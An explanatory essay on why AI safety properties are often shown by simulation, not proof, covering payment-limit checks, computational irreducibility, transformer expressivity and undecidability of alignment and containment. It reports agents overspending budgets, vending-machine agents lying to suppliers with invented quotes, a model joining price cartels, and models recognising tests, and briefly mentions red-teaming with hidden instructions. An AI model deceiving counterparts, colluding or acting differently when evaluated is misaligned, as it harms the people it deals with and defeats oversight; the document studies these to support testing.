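# When simulation must stand in for proof of AI safety properties

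## Proving, testing and simulating an AI system

Before a company or a government uses an AI system, it usually wants to know what the system will and will not do. Engineers have two broad ways to find out. They can reason from a description of the system, such as its program code, to a conclusion about everything it could do, or they can run the system, record what happens and generalise from the record. For language models, the text-producing programs behind most current AI products, engineers rely mostly on running the system, although some claims about these models can still be proved.

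Suppose a firm gives a language model 500 dollars to keep its office stocked. This purchasing agent searches for sellers, writes to them, haggles over prices and orders goods. The firm wants to be sure that the agent never spends more than 500 dollars and does not mislead the sellers.

A few lines of ordinary code enforce the spending limit. The language model has no access to the bank account and can only write payment requests, which this program handles. The program keeps a running total *s*, which starts at zero. When a request for an amount *a* arrives, the program checks that *a* is positive and that *s* + *a* is no more than 500. If both hold, it pays and replaces *s* with *s* + *a*. Otherwise it pays nothing and leaves *s* unchanged. The total provably never exceeds 500, whatever requests arrive and however many there are, because it starts at zero and each request either leaves it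 unchanged or changes it to a number that has just passed the check.

The argument does not depend on any fact about the language model, so it would hold even if the model's outputs were random. It does depend on details of the code. Without the check that *a* is positive, a request for minus 200 dollars would lower the running total and allow overspending. The argument also assumes that the program handles one request at a time and that there is no other route to the account. Proofs about AI systems often extend no further than assumptions like these. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern of running every output through a check and substituting a harmless output for any that fails. The guarantee then holds for any model that is certain to finish its computation. They acknowledge that writing the check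 is the hard part.

Putting the limit into the model's instructions is a much weaker safeguard. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate with one another over real products, and instructed each buyer to accept a deal only if it was within budget. Buyers overspent in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of the same research, describes a buyer's agent that had $500 for an iPhone and committed to paying $900. Newer models may well do better, but even a very low rate of overspending falls short of the payment program's guarantee.

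Nobody knows how to write a check in a few lines for whether an agent misleads sellers. The check would have to establish whether a sentence in an email is false, and whether the agent had the means to know that. So the firm has to run the agent and see whether it misleads them. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run small businesses, published a close case in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In September 2026 it gave each of three new models 500 dollars, a vending machine and a simulated year in which to make money. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying 1.35 dollars per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid 1.00. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same developer, had never done so on the same benchmark. This difference was visible in the emails and reasoning the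 models wrote during the simulation. The final score would not have revealed it, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on its bank balance at the end of the year.

### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a set length. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

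The model calculates the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers called weights. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 235 billion weights. A computer sets them during training, without a programmer choosing any of them. It adjusts them a little at a time, first so that the model predicts existing text better and later so that its answers get higher scores from people or automatic graders.

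Anyone who has the file of weights therefore has a complete description of the model, and could in principle work out its next token with pencil and paper. But they cannot look up whether the model will invent a competing quote. A reader can follow the payment program line by line, and each line has a job that its author gave it. A single weight instead plays a small part in a vast number of outputs, and the model's behaviour comes from all the weights acting together on a particular text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover readable structure from the weights, and some developers already use their techniques alongside other tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, consider it unclear how much practical value the techniques add over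 simpler methods.

A language model becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop. The surrounding program, often called a scaffold, adds a description of the available tools to the model's text. For the purchasing agent, these would be web search, email and payment. When the model writes the name of a tool and the necessary details in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop makes prediction harder because a seller's reply on Monday becomes part of the text from which the model computes its email on Tuesday, so a small difference early on can change everything after it. Melo and colleagues add that a loop can run forever even if every call to the model finishes, which is one reason to cap the number of steps.

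### Three forms of safety property

A safety property is a statement about what a system does or does not do, precise enough to be either true or false. "The agent is honest" is too vague. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs had to decide what would count as a lie. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. With a rule like that, the firm can make three kinds of definite claims about its purchasing agent.

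One kind of claim is that the agent never does something, such as lie to a seller. A single lie refutes this claim, but honest runs cannot prove it, because the agent might lie in the next situation. The standard is very hard for a language model to meet on its own, because sampling gives every token some probability, usually tiny, unless the designers cut off the unlikely ones, so almost any sentence could come out eventually. The spending limit avoids this problem only because the model has to go through the payment program to spend money.

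A claim can also concern a rate, such as that the agent lies less than once in every 1,000 negotiations. A single lie does not refute such a claim, but the claim must state which uses it covers, because the rate depends on the mix of uses. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, buyers had budgets at five levels, from well below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, and the researchers had set some of those budgets below cost to see whether agents would walk away. On those data, a firm whose budgets always covered the retail price would have seen no overspending, while a firm that was always short of money would have seen more than the published averages.

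The loosest claim, "tends to", describes what a system usually does under stated conditions, often in comparison with another system. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of the games in which it shared a market with rivals. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Six games are enough to support the claim that Opus 5 tends to collude in that setting, but would be far too few to show that another model colludes less than once in 1,000 games. People deciding whether to use a system often want to know the rate of a behavior, or that it never happens, but have evidence only of a tendency.

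### What the methods are

A proof, or derivation, establishes a property by reasoning from a description of the system, and covers every case the description allows. The formal statement of the property is the specification. If the property concerns effects outside the computer, the proof also needs a world model, a formal description of the environment. Testing means running the actual system on particular inputs and checking whether its behavior satisfies the property, so it covers only the cases somebody tried. In a simulation, a model replaces part of the situation, usually the world around the AI. The categories overlap, since most tests of agents are also simulations.

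Verification means checking that a program or a model does what its specification says, either by proof, as with the payment program, or by testing. Bengio and colleagues think formal methods can be used for code, scaffolds and containment measures, but cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. People who build simulations use "validation" to mean checking that a model matches the part of the world they want to draw conclusions about. (Bengio and colleagues use it to mean checking that a specification meets the needs of users or society.) Both checks matter in the vending machine runs, where the simulated supplier matched the price in Opus 5.5's false quote. Verification can show whether the simulation's code handled that exchange as its designers intended, but inspecting the code cannot show whether a real wholesaler would have given in so easily, which is a question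 of validation.

### An exact copy in a modelled world

Engineers simulate a bridge using equations for steel, wind and traffic. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and approximates clouds smaller than a box. Both simulations model the object of interest itself, so anyone who relies on the results has to ask how closely the model resembles the object.

Because an AI system is software, a tester can copy a purchasing agent's weights, scaffold and payment program to another machine. The test then runs the agent itself, which makes the problem much narrower than in most other simulation. Given the same text and settings, the copy and the original produce each output with practically the same probability. If the agent is honest in the test but dishonest in use, the cause is therefore chance, changed software or different text. A simulated supplier only has to send the emails that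 a real one would send.

However, the same agent can give different outputs for identical inputs, even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) relays an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects how the hardware groups its additions, which changes the rounding. Pan (2026), in *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism*, reports the company's demonstration, in which a thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B produced 80 different completions that first diverged at around the 103rd token. After engineers fixed the order of the arithmetic, all thousand were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extends the fix to random sampling, using a seed number that lets a tester repeat the same random choices, and reports an average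 slowdown of about 34%. Exact repeatability matters most for reproducing a particular failure, and probably matters much less for estimating how often failures occur.

Nobody can copy the sellers an agent deals with, so Zhu and colleagues used a second language model as the seller. They used GPT-4o to estimate each product's wholesale cost and to judge whether the two sides had struck a deal. They acknowledge that this setup may differ from real bargaining. Some testers use real surroundings instead. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines that AI agents managed for real customers in the offices of several companies. Such trials are slower, and the mistakes cost real money. Simulated surroundings remain the usual choice, although the agent may recognise them as a test. Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest this, according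 to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

One way to combine the copied AI with modelled surroundings is a sandbox test, in which the agent works inside a closed computing environment where its actions cannot affect outside systems. The purchasing agent could email invented sellers and pay them from an empty account while the testers record every step.

Red teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red team might play a seller who coaxes the agent into revealing its budget, or hide an instruction to the agent in a product page. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best current practice combines human and automated attacks.

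An agent-based model simulates many actors, each following its own rules, to see what arises from their interaction. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes experiments in which language models ran vending machines alone for a simulated year, and also in groups of four, in a shared market where they could email their rivals. Price-fixing can appear only in the shared market, so testing each agent alone would miss it.

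Anyone deciding whether the purchasing agent is fit for use faces two questions. The first is which claims about it an engineer can derive from its code and design, which they can support only by running it, and why. The second is how strong a claim simulation, sandbox tests and red teaming can support when running the system is the only option, and what the testers would have to show in each case.

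## Computational irreducibility and what it implies for AI systems

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that nobody can guarantee by reasoning in advance that a sufficiently powerful AI will behave well. His argument rests on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can find its later state much faster than carrying out its steps. Wolfram developed the idea in the 1980s by studying cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs.

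An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule gives the new value for each combination. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Some of these rules have shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that if Rule 158 starts from a single 1 in a row of 0s, every even-numbered row is the block 1110 repeated, with a 1 at the end. The millionth row is therefore 500,000 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. Computing it row by row would take about a trillion cell updates.

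Nobody has found a comparable pattern in Rule 110, although it is just as easy to state. A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row for this rule. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. Rule 110 is therefore universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

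### Wolfram's argument about AI

Wolfram's argument starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, electronics or cellular automata. If it is true, a person or computer trying to predict such a system has no computational advantage over it, and in general has to do about as much work as the system does. The principle is a conjecture, which Wolfram supports with many examples.

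Wolfram then applies irreducibility to AI. An AI that makes full use of computation will be irreducible, and even a simpler one may have to act in an irreducible environment, such as the weather. To be sure that rules would make an AI "never do anything bad", its designers would have to know what it will do in every situation, including situations that have never occurred. If the AI or its environment is irreducible, they can only find out by waiting. Wolfram gives the example of an AI in charge of important decisions when an unprecedented earthquake strikes, one that its tests did not include, however well they went.

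For the same reason, Wolfram thinks nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word. The only systematic remedy he sees is to build AI systems that are not computationally irreducible, which would give up part of what computers can do.

Wolfram holds that even an irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without running the system. In a particular automaton, for example, the leftmost cell might always be black. He also thinks that a single pass through a neural network, in which data goes from input to output without looping back, is too shallow a computation to be irreducible. ChatGPT feeds its own text back into the network, and he suspects that this makes it formally capable of any computation, though he thought that in practice it did almost nothing but shallow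 computation.

Because pockets of reducibility exist, the argument rules out a guarantee only for properties that lie outside them, and Wolfram gives no method for telling which properties those are. Fully predicting the purchasing agent would mean predicting every email it will ever write, but the spending limit concerns only its payments. The firm can therefore prove that the agent stays within the limit without being able to predict any of the emails.

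### Making the idea exact

Zwirn and Delahaye show that the obvious definitions of irreducibility fail. For any single row of an automaton, the fastest program just prints a stored answer, so the definition has to concern one program that is correct for every row number *n*. Requiring that program to pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton is too strict, because a program might compute a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one, which would not count as a shortcut. But requiring only that no program be faster is too weak, because a program could take just as long by an entirely different route.

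Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility allows small departures from the automaton's path. Let *E*ₙ be the state after *n* steps, and let *T*(*n*) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step program needs to produce *E*₁ through *E*ₙ in order. The average time per state is then *T*(*n*)/*n*. Another program approximates this one if it produces, in order, intermediate results from which a fixed procedure can recover each state, and if the recovery time becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n* as *n* grows. A process is irreducible if every program that computes *E*ₙ from *n* is such an approximation. Every such program must therefore compute something very close to each earlier state, and Zwirn and Delahaye prove that none can be faster than the simulation itself.

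This definition is hard to apply, and Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether Rule 30 or Rule 110 satisfies it. Zwirn (2013) refines the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* and describes how other researchers rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. A process that looks irreducible may therefore have a shortcut that is visible only in a different description.

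There is a firmer result about universal Turing machines, which take a description of any other machine and reproduce what it does. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that nobody can speed up such a machine by more than a factor of about log²(*n*). For *n* equal to one million, the squared logarithm in base 2 is about 400, and it grows very slowly. The proof combines two known facts:

- A universal machine with several tapes can run any other machine's program with only a logarithmic slowdown.
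- Some problems take more than about *n*² steps on any machine, but no more than about *n*² log²(*n*).

With a larger speed-up, the universal machine could solve those problems in *n*² steps, which is impossible. So no general method can find the results of arbitrary programs much sooner than running them would. Some programs, such as Rule 158, still have enormous shortcuts.

A firm can save time on some tasks by using many processors at once. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but a large group can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Within P, the class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time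 that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every other problem in P.

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. They showed that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, whereas earlier constructions had an exponential one. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that, unless P equals NC, which most researchers doubt, a polynomial number of parallel processors cannot predict Rule 110 in polylogarithmic time. The result concerns the hardest starting rows and does not rule out smaller savings, such as halving the time.

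Similar results exist for simple models of the physical world, and they bear on Wolfram's argument about the environment. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* covers lattice gases, in which particles move and collide on a grid. Under a further unproved assumption, predicting *t* steps takes at least about √*t* steps even in parallel, and the paper conjectures that no method is faster than explicit simulation. Irreducibility is much harder to establish for a real environment, and *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) acknowledges both theoretical and practical obstacles to proving it for a physical system. Wolfram's premise about the environment is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for an office supply market.

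In practice, someone testing the purchasing agent probably cannot skip ahead. To see how the agent behaves in its 300th negotiation, with the records of the earlier ones in its text, they have to run the first 299. With a thousand computers, they can run a thousand trials in parallel, but each trial still takes just as long.

### Predicting less than everything

The main objection to Wolfram is that his reasoning assumes a need for complete precision, as the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld observe in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Physicists rarely want to know the position of every molecule in a gas, and are usually content with its temperature and pressure. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for simpler descriptions of cellular automata, in which the descriptions have simple rules of their own.

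Their method is called coarse-graining. They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and replace each block with a single symbol. This replacement, the projection *P*, throws information away. They then look for a new automaton *B* that correctly predicts the symbols without using the discarded details. If *f*_A is one step of the original automaton and *f*_B is one step of the new one, the two have to satisfy a commuting condition for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*:

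*P*(*f*_A^(*Tt*)(*a*)) = *f*_B^*t*(*P*(*a*))

The left side is the row produced by running the original automaton for *Tt* steps and then simplifying the result. The right side is the row produced by simplifying the starting row and then running the new automaton for *t* steps. The two rows must be the same. The constant *T* is the number of original steps per new step, and it equals *N* in Israeli and Goldenfeld's construction.

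A computer can check the condition for any proposed projection by trying a finite number of cases, because a block's content after *N* steps depends only on the starting content of that block and its two neighbours. Whenever two such groups of three blocks look the same after projection, the blocks they produce must also look the same after projection. Otherwise, the discarded details affect the simplified system's future, and the projection fails.

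Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The rows look random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and replace each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0. To find the new rule for these blocks, we need to know when a block will read 111 after three steps.

Three neighbouring 1s depend on five cells in the row before, *p q r s t*. Each of the triples *pqr*, *qrs* and *rst* has to be 111, 100 or 001. None of these starts with 01, so *pqr* cannot be 001. It cannot be 100 either, because *qrs* would then have to be 001, and *rst* would start with 01. So *pqr* is 111, which forces the other two triples to be 111 as well. Three 1s can therefore come only from five 1s. By the same reasoning, the five come only from seven and the seven only from nine. Conversely, nine 1s always leave three in the middle after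 three steps.

A block therefore reads 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks read 111 at the start. In the simplified row, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, which is Rule 128. This rule has an easy shortcut: after *t* steps, a cell is 1 if it and the *t* cells on either side of it were all 1 at the start. The shortcut shows which blocks of Rule 146 will read 111 after three million steps, without running Rule 146. The finer pattern still can't be predicted this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld show in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that a small change to the starting row can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area while the simplified rows stay identical.

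Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left and right or 0 and 1. The physicists suspect that more computing power would have produced coarse-grainings for these as well. However, the 240 include cases in which the new automaton is as complex as the old one, or in which the projection discards very little, so having a coarse-graining does not show that an automaton is predictable. For Rule 110 with blocks of six cells, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 64 possible blocks only to 63 symbols. No one has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible to begin with, either.

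### A proof about Rule 110

The decisive example is a different coarse-graining of Rule 110, because that rule is known to be universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld observed that the pattern 01010 can occur in Rule 110's starting row but never afterwards. This can be proved from the rule's table alone, in which 000, 100 and 111 give 0 and the other five triples give 1.

Suppose that 01010 does appear after some step. Those five cells depend on seven cells in the row before, *a b c d e f g*. The triples *abc*, *bcd*, *cde*, *def* and *efg* have to give 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The middle triple, *cde*, gives 0, so there are three cases:

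- If *cde* is 000, then *bcd* ends in 00 and gives 0 whatever *b* is. It had to give 1.
- If *cde* is 100, then *def* starts with 00 and gives 1 only if *f* is 1. But then *efg* starts with 01 and gives 1 whatever *g* is. It had to give 0.
- If *cde* is 111, then *bcd* ends in 11 and gives 1 only if *b* is 0. But then *abc* ends in 01 and gives 1 whatever *a* is. It had to give 0.

In Rule 110, no row can lead to one that contains 01010. This is true of every history, however long it runs and however complicated the computation it carries out. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard any universal automaton as irreducible, whereas under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition the status of Rule 110 is open. The choice of definition makes no difference here, because the result covers every history, including any irreducible ones. An irreducible process can have provable invariants, so irreducibility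 alone does not show that a guarantee is impossible.

The proof works much like the one for the payment program. Both show that no single step can produce the forbidden result, so they hold for a run of any length, even if no one can predict its details.

A defender of Wolfram could reply that the absence of 01010 is trivial. Israeli and Goldenfeld agree, since any automaton that loses information has some rows it cannot reach. They looked for better examples among other universal automata, including one by Albert and Culik with 14 possible values per cell and some unspecified entries in its table. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled those entries with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, and could then reduce the automaton to one with four values in which nothing ever changes. The simplified version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores everything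 else.

They also describe a purpose-built automaton in which each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, so the whole is as complex as Rule 110, but the digits are easy to predict. This suggests a remedy missing from Wolfram's essay. Designers can leave a system irreducible as a whole if they can separate the part that matters for safety and give it a simple rule. The payment program does roughly this for spending, although it has to respond to the model's requests, whereas the digits change independently of the letters.

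But Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that a system determines which projections are valid, and an observer can only choose among those. Suppose the firm describes its agent as either "honest so far" or "has lied". Two negotiations may both be honest so far, but one contains a remark by the seller that later leads the agent to invent a competing quote. The same simplified state then has two different futures, so this description fails the commuting condition. A richer description might satisfy it, but nobody has found one. Honesty may well lie outside the pockets of reducibility, as Wolfram would expect, while the spending limit lies inside one because an engineer designed it to be predictable.

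### Properties that only a simulation can reveal

The philosopher Mark Bedau's concept of weak emergence applies to individual properties of a system. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he considers systems made of many small parts that follow known rules. He calls a large-scale property of such a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from those rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

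Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of them are. A square of four live cells never changes. Each of the four has three live neighbours, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so a reader can prove this without a simulation. The R pentomino, a shape of five live cells, grows irregularly and throws off debris. Bedau asks whether it grows for ever, and knows of no way to find out except by running it. A run shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

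Both shapes obey the same rules, but only one seems impossible to predict without simulation. An AI system's predictability therefore has to be assessed separately for each property and each set of starting conditions, because classifying the whole system as predictable or unpredictable is too crude.

Bedau also treats a simulation as a kind of derivation. Once the rules and all the external conditions are fixed, the run determines what happens in that case. If the rules involve chance, he counts each random outcome as an external condition. For the purchasing agent, these conditions would include the sellers' emails and the random choices of tokens. A single run with all of them fixed establishes with certainty whether the agent lies in that negotiation, but not whether it would lie if the seller worded an email differently. Bedau briefly extends his idea to laws that hold across a range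 of starting conditions and can be derived only from many simulations. A claim about how often an agent lies would be of this type.

Bedau insists that weak emergence does not depend on human ignorance. A being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate, because no other derivation exists. This makes the concept precise but hard to apply, since someone would have to prove that there is no shortcut. For the R pentomino, Bedau can report only that nobody knows of one. Similarly, when engineers say that they can learn about an AI's honesty only by running it, they are usually describing the limits of today's methods, which a better theory of neural networks could change.

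In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that Bedau's condition is not sufficient and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that they can be described much more briefly than by listing every detail. This requirement helps separate real patterns from disorder. It matters less for safety, because a firm would want to know about its agent's lies even if they followed no pattern.

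### How much a language model can compute

Mathematicians have since made Wolfram's remark about shallow computation exact. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel and passes its results to the next. A longer text gives each layer more work but adds no layers, so the number of consecutive stages in one pass stays the same.

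Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what such networks can compute. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Their comparison uses four classes of yes-or-no problems, with *n* standing for the length of the input:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow polynomially with *n*, and each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
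- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count and to take averages.
- LOGSPACE contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a working memory that grows only like the logarithm of *n*.
- PTIME is another name for P, the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuit can compute the majority function. They have not proved that any later class is larger than TC0, not even PTIME, although most researchers believe that PTIME is much larger.

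A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0 if it stores numbers with about log *n* bits of precision. To prove this, researchers replace each operation inside a layer with a small circuit and connect the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed.

The limit changes when the model writes intermediate text, called chain-of-thought, before it answers, because it can then build on its earlier results.

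| Intermediate tokens allowed | What a suitable transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | All problems solvable in linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs for longer texts show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by using the text in place of the tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up all the movements so far, which gives the machine's current position. It then looks back for the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there.

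Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) connect these results with Rule 110 in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size and low depth can solve it, and they assume, as most researchers do, that PTIME contains such problems. On that assumption, a transformer cannot predict Rule 110 in general in one pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and the number of steps to predict can grow without limit. With chain-of-thought, the transformer can write out the rows one after another, which amounts to running the automaton.

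So Wolfram was right that one pass is shallow, and right to suspect that feeding the text back removes the limit. He judged in 2023 that ChatGPT did almost only shallow computation in practice, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use intermediate reasoning. The purchasing agent also adds to its text with every email and tool result, so over a long negotiation the theory sets no useful limit on how complicated its computation can become.

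These results describe idealised models. They show that some setting of the weights would carry out a given computation, but not that training would produce that setting. The result for PTIME uses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of the text. The result for unlimited text assumes no maximum text length, though every real model has one. This second result is relevant mainly because a system that can run any program also falls under Rice's theorem, which limits what any algorithm can determine about programs.

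The results also concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fast parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard linking such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

Even a model that never wrote intermediate text could be hard to prove safe. Irreducibility concerns the work needed to predict one run, whereas a claim that a model never produces a certain output covers every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. A computer can evaluate a shallow circuit on one input almost instantly. But if the circuit is an AND of many ORs, deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

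## Arguments that AI safety cannot be decided by any algorithm

A computer can always solve a satisfiability problem by trying every input, though this may take too long to be practical. For some questions about programs, no algorithm works in every case, however much time it has. Several researchers argue that whether an AI system is safe is one of these questions. The strength of their arguments depends on whether the question covers every possible program or one particular system.

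### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer to every instance in finite time. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Suppose an algorithm, *H*, could correctly determine whether any program stops on any given input. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes the code of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. *D* loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When *D* is given its own code, it therefore loops forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will loop forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot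 exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. An algorithm can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that is a fact about the code. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever outputs a lie, because that is a non-trivial semantic property.

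Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its designers intended. They assume that the designers have already written a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Their question is whether an algorithm could verify that a system satisfies the judge on every input. They show that such a verifier would also solve the halting problem:

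1. Take any program *M* and any input *i*.
2. Write a new program *M′* that begins by simulating *M* on *i*.
3. If the simulation ends, *M′* goes on to behave in a way that has the property in question. If the simulation never ends, *M′* never gets that far and lacks the property.
4. Run the verifier on *M′*. Its answer also settles whether *M* halts on *i*.

A claim that a system never does something requires the reverse construction. A program that runs forever without acting satisfies such a claim, so *M′* has to finish with a forbidden action. *M′* is then safe exactly when *M* does not halt.

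A purchasing agent could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and lie to a seller as soon as it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the agent is honest forever if and only if the conjecture is true. A verifier that worked for all possible agents would have to settle this conjecture and every other one that a single counterexample could refute.

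### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly: a control program must stop a machine from acting whenever the machine's program *R*, given the state of the world *D*, would harm people, and must let it act otherwise. The control program must therefore decide whether *R* does harm on *D*. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs any Turing machine *T* on an input *I* in isolation and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is harmful.

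To extend the argument from all programs to a superintelligence, they also assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. The superintelligence might then run HaltHarm or an equivalent program.

The theorem concerns only control programs that never err in either direction, meaning that they block every harmful action and allow all others. It doesn't rule out a program that blocks every action, which contains the machine perfectly, or one that allows only actions from a short list of provably harmless ones, which is more useful and still safe. These cautious programs, however, block some harmless actions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for programs that act as gatekeepers to AI agents. A hypothetical device that solved the halting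 problem would remove the limit for safety, but not for two other requirements that the paper places on a gatekeeper.

The ability to run any program is also not enough to make harm undecidable. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet the pattern 01010 provably never appears after its starting row. The undecidability argument works only if the machine can perform the harmful operation after an arbitrary computation. The purchasing agent cannot overspend in this way because it can spend money only through the payment program's check, but nobody knows how to write a similar check for harm to people in general.

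In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers reason about specific programs every day, and have even proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. To the added premise, CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

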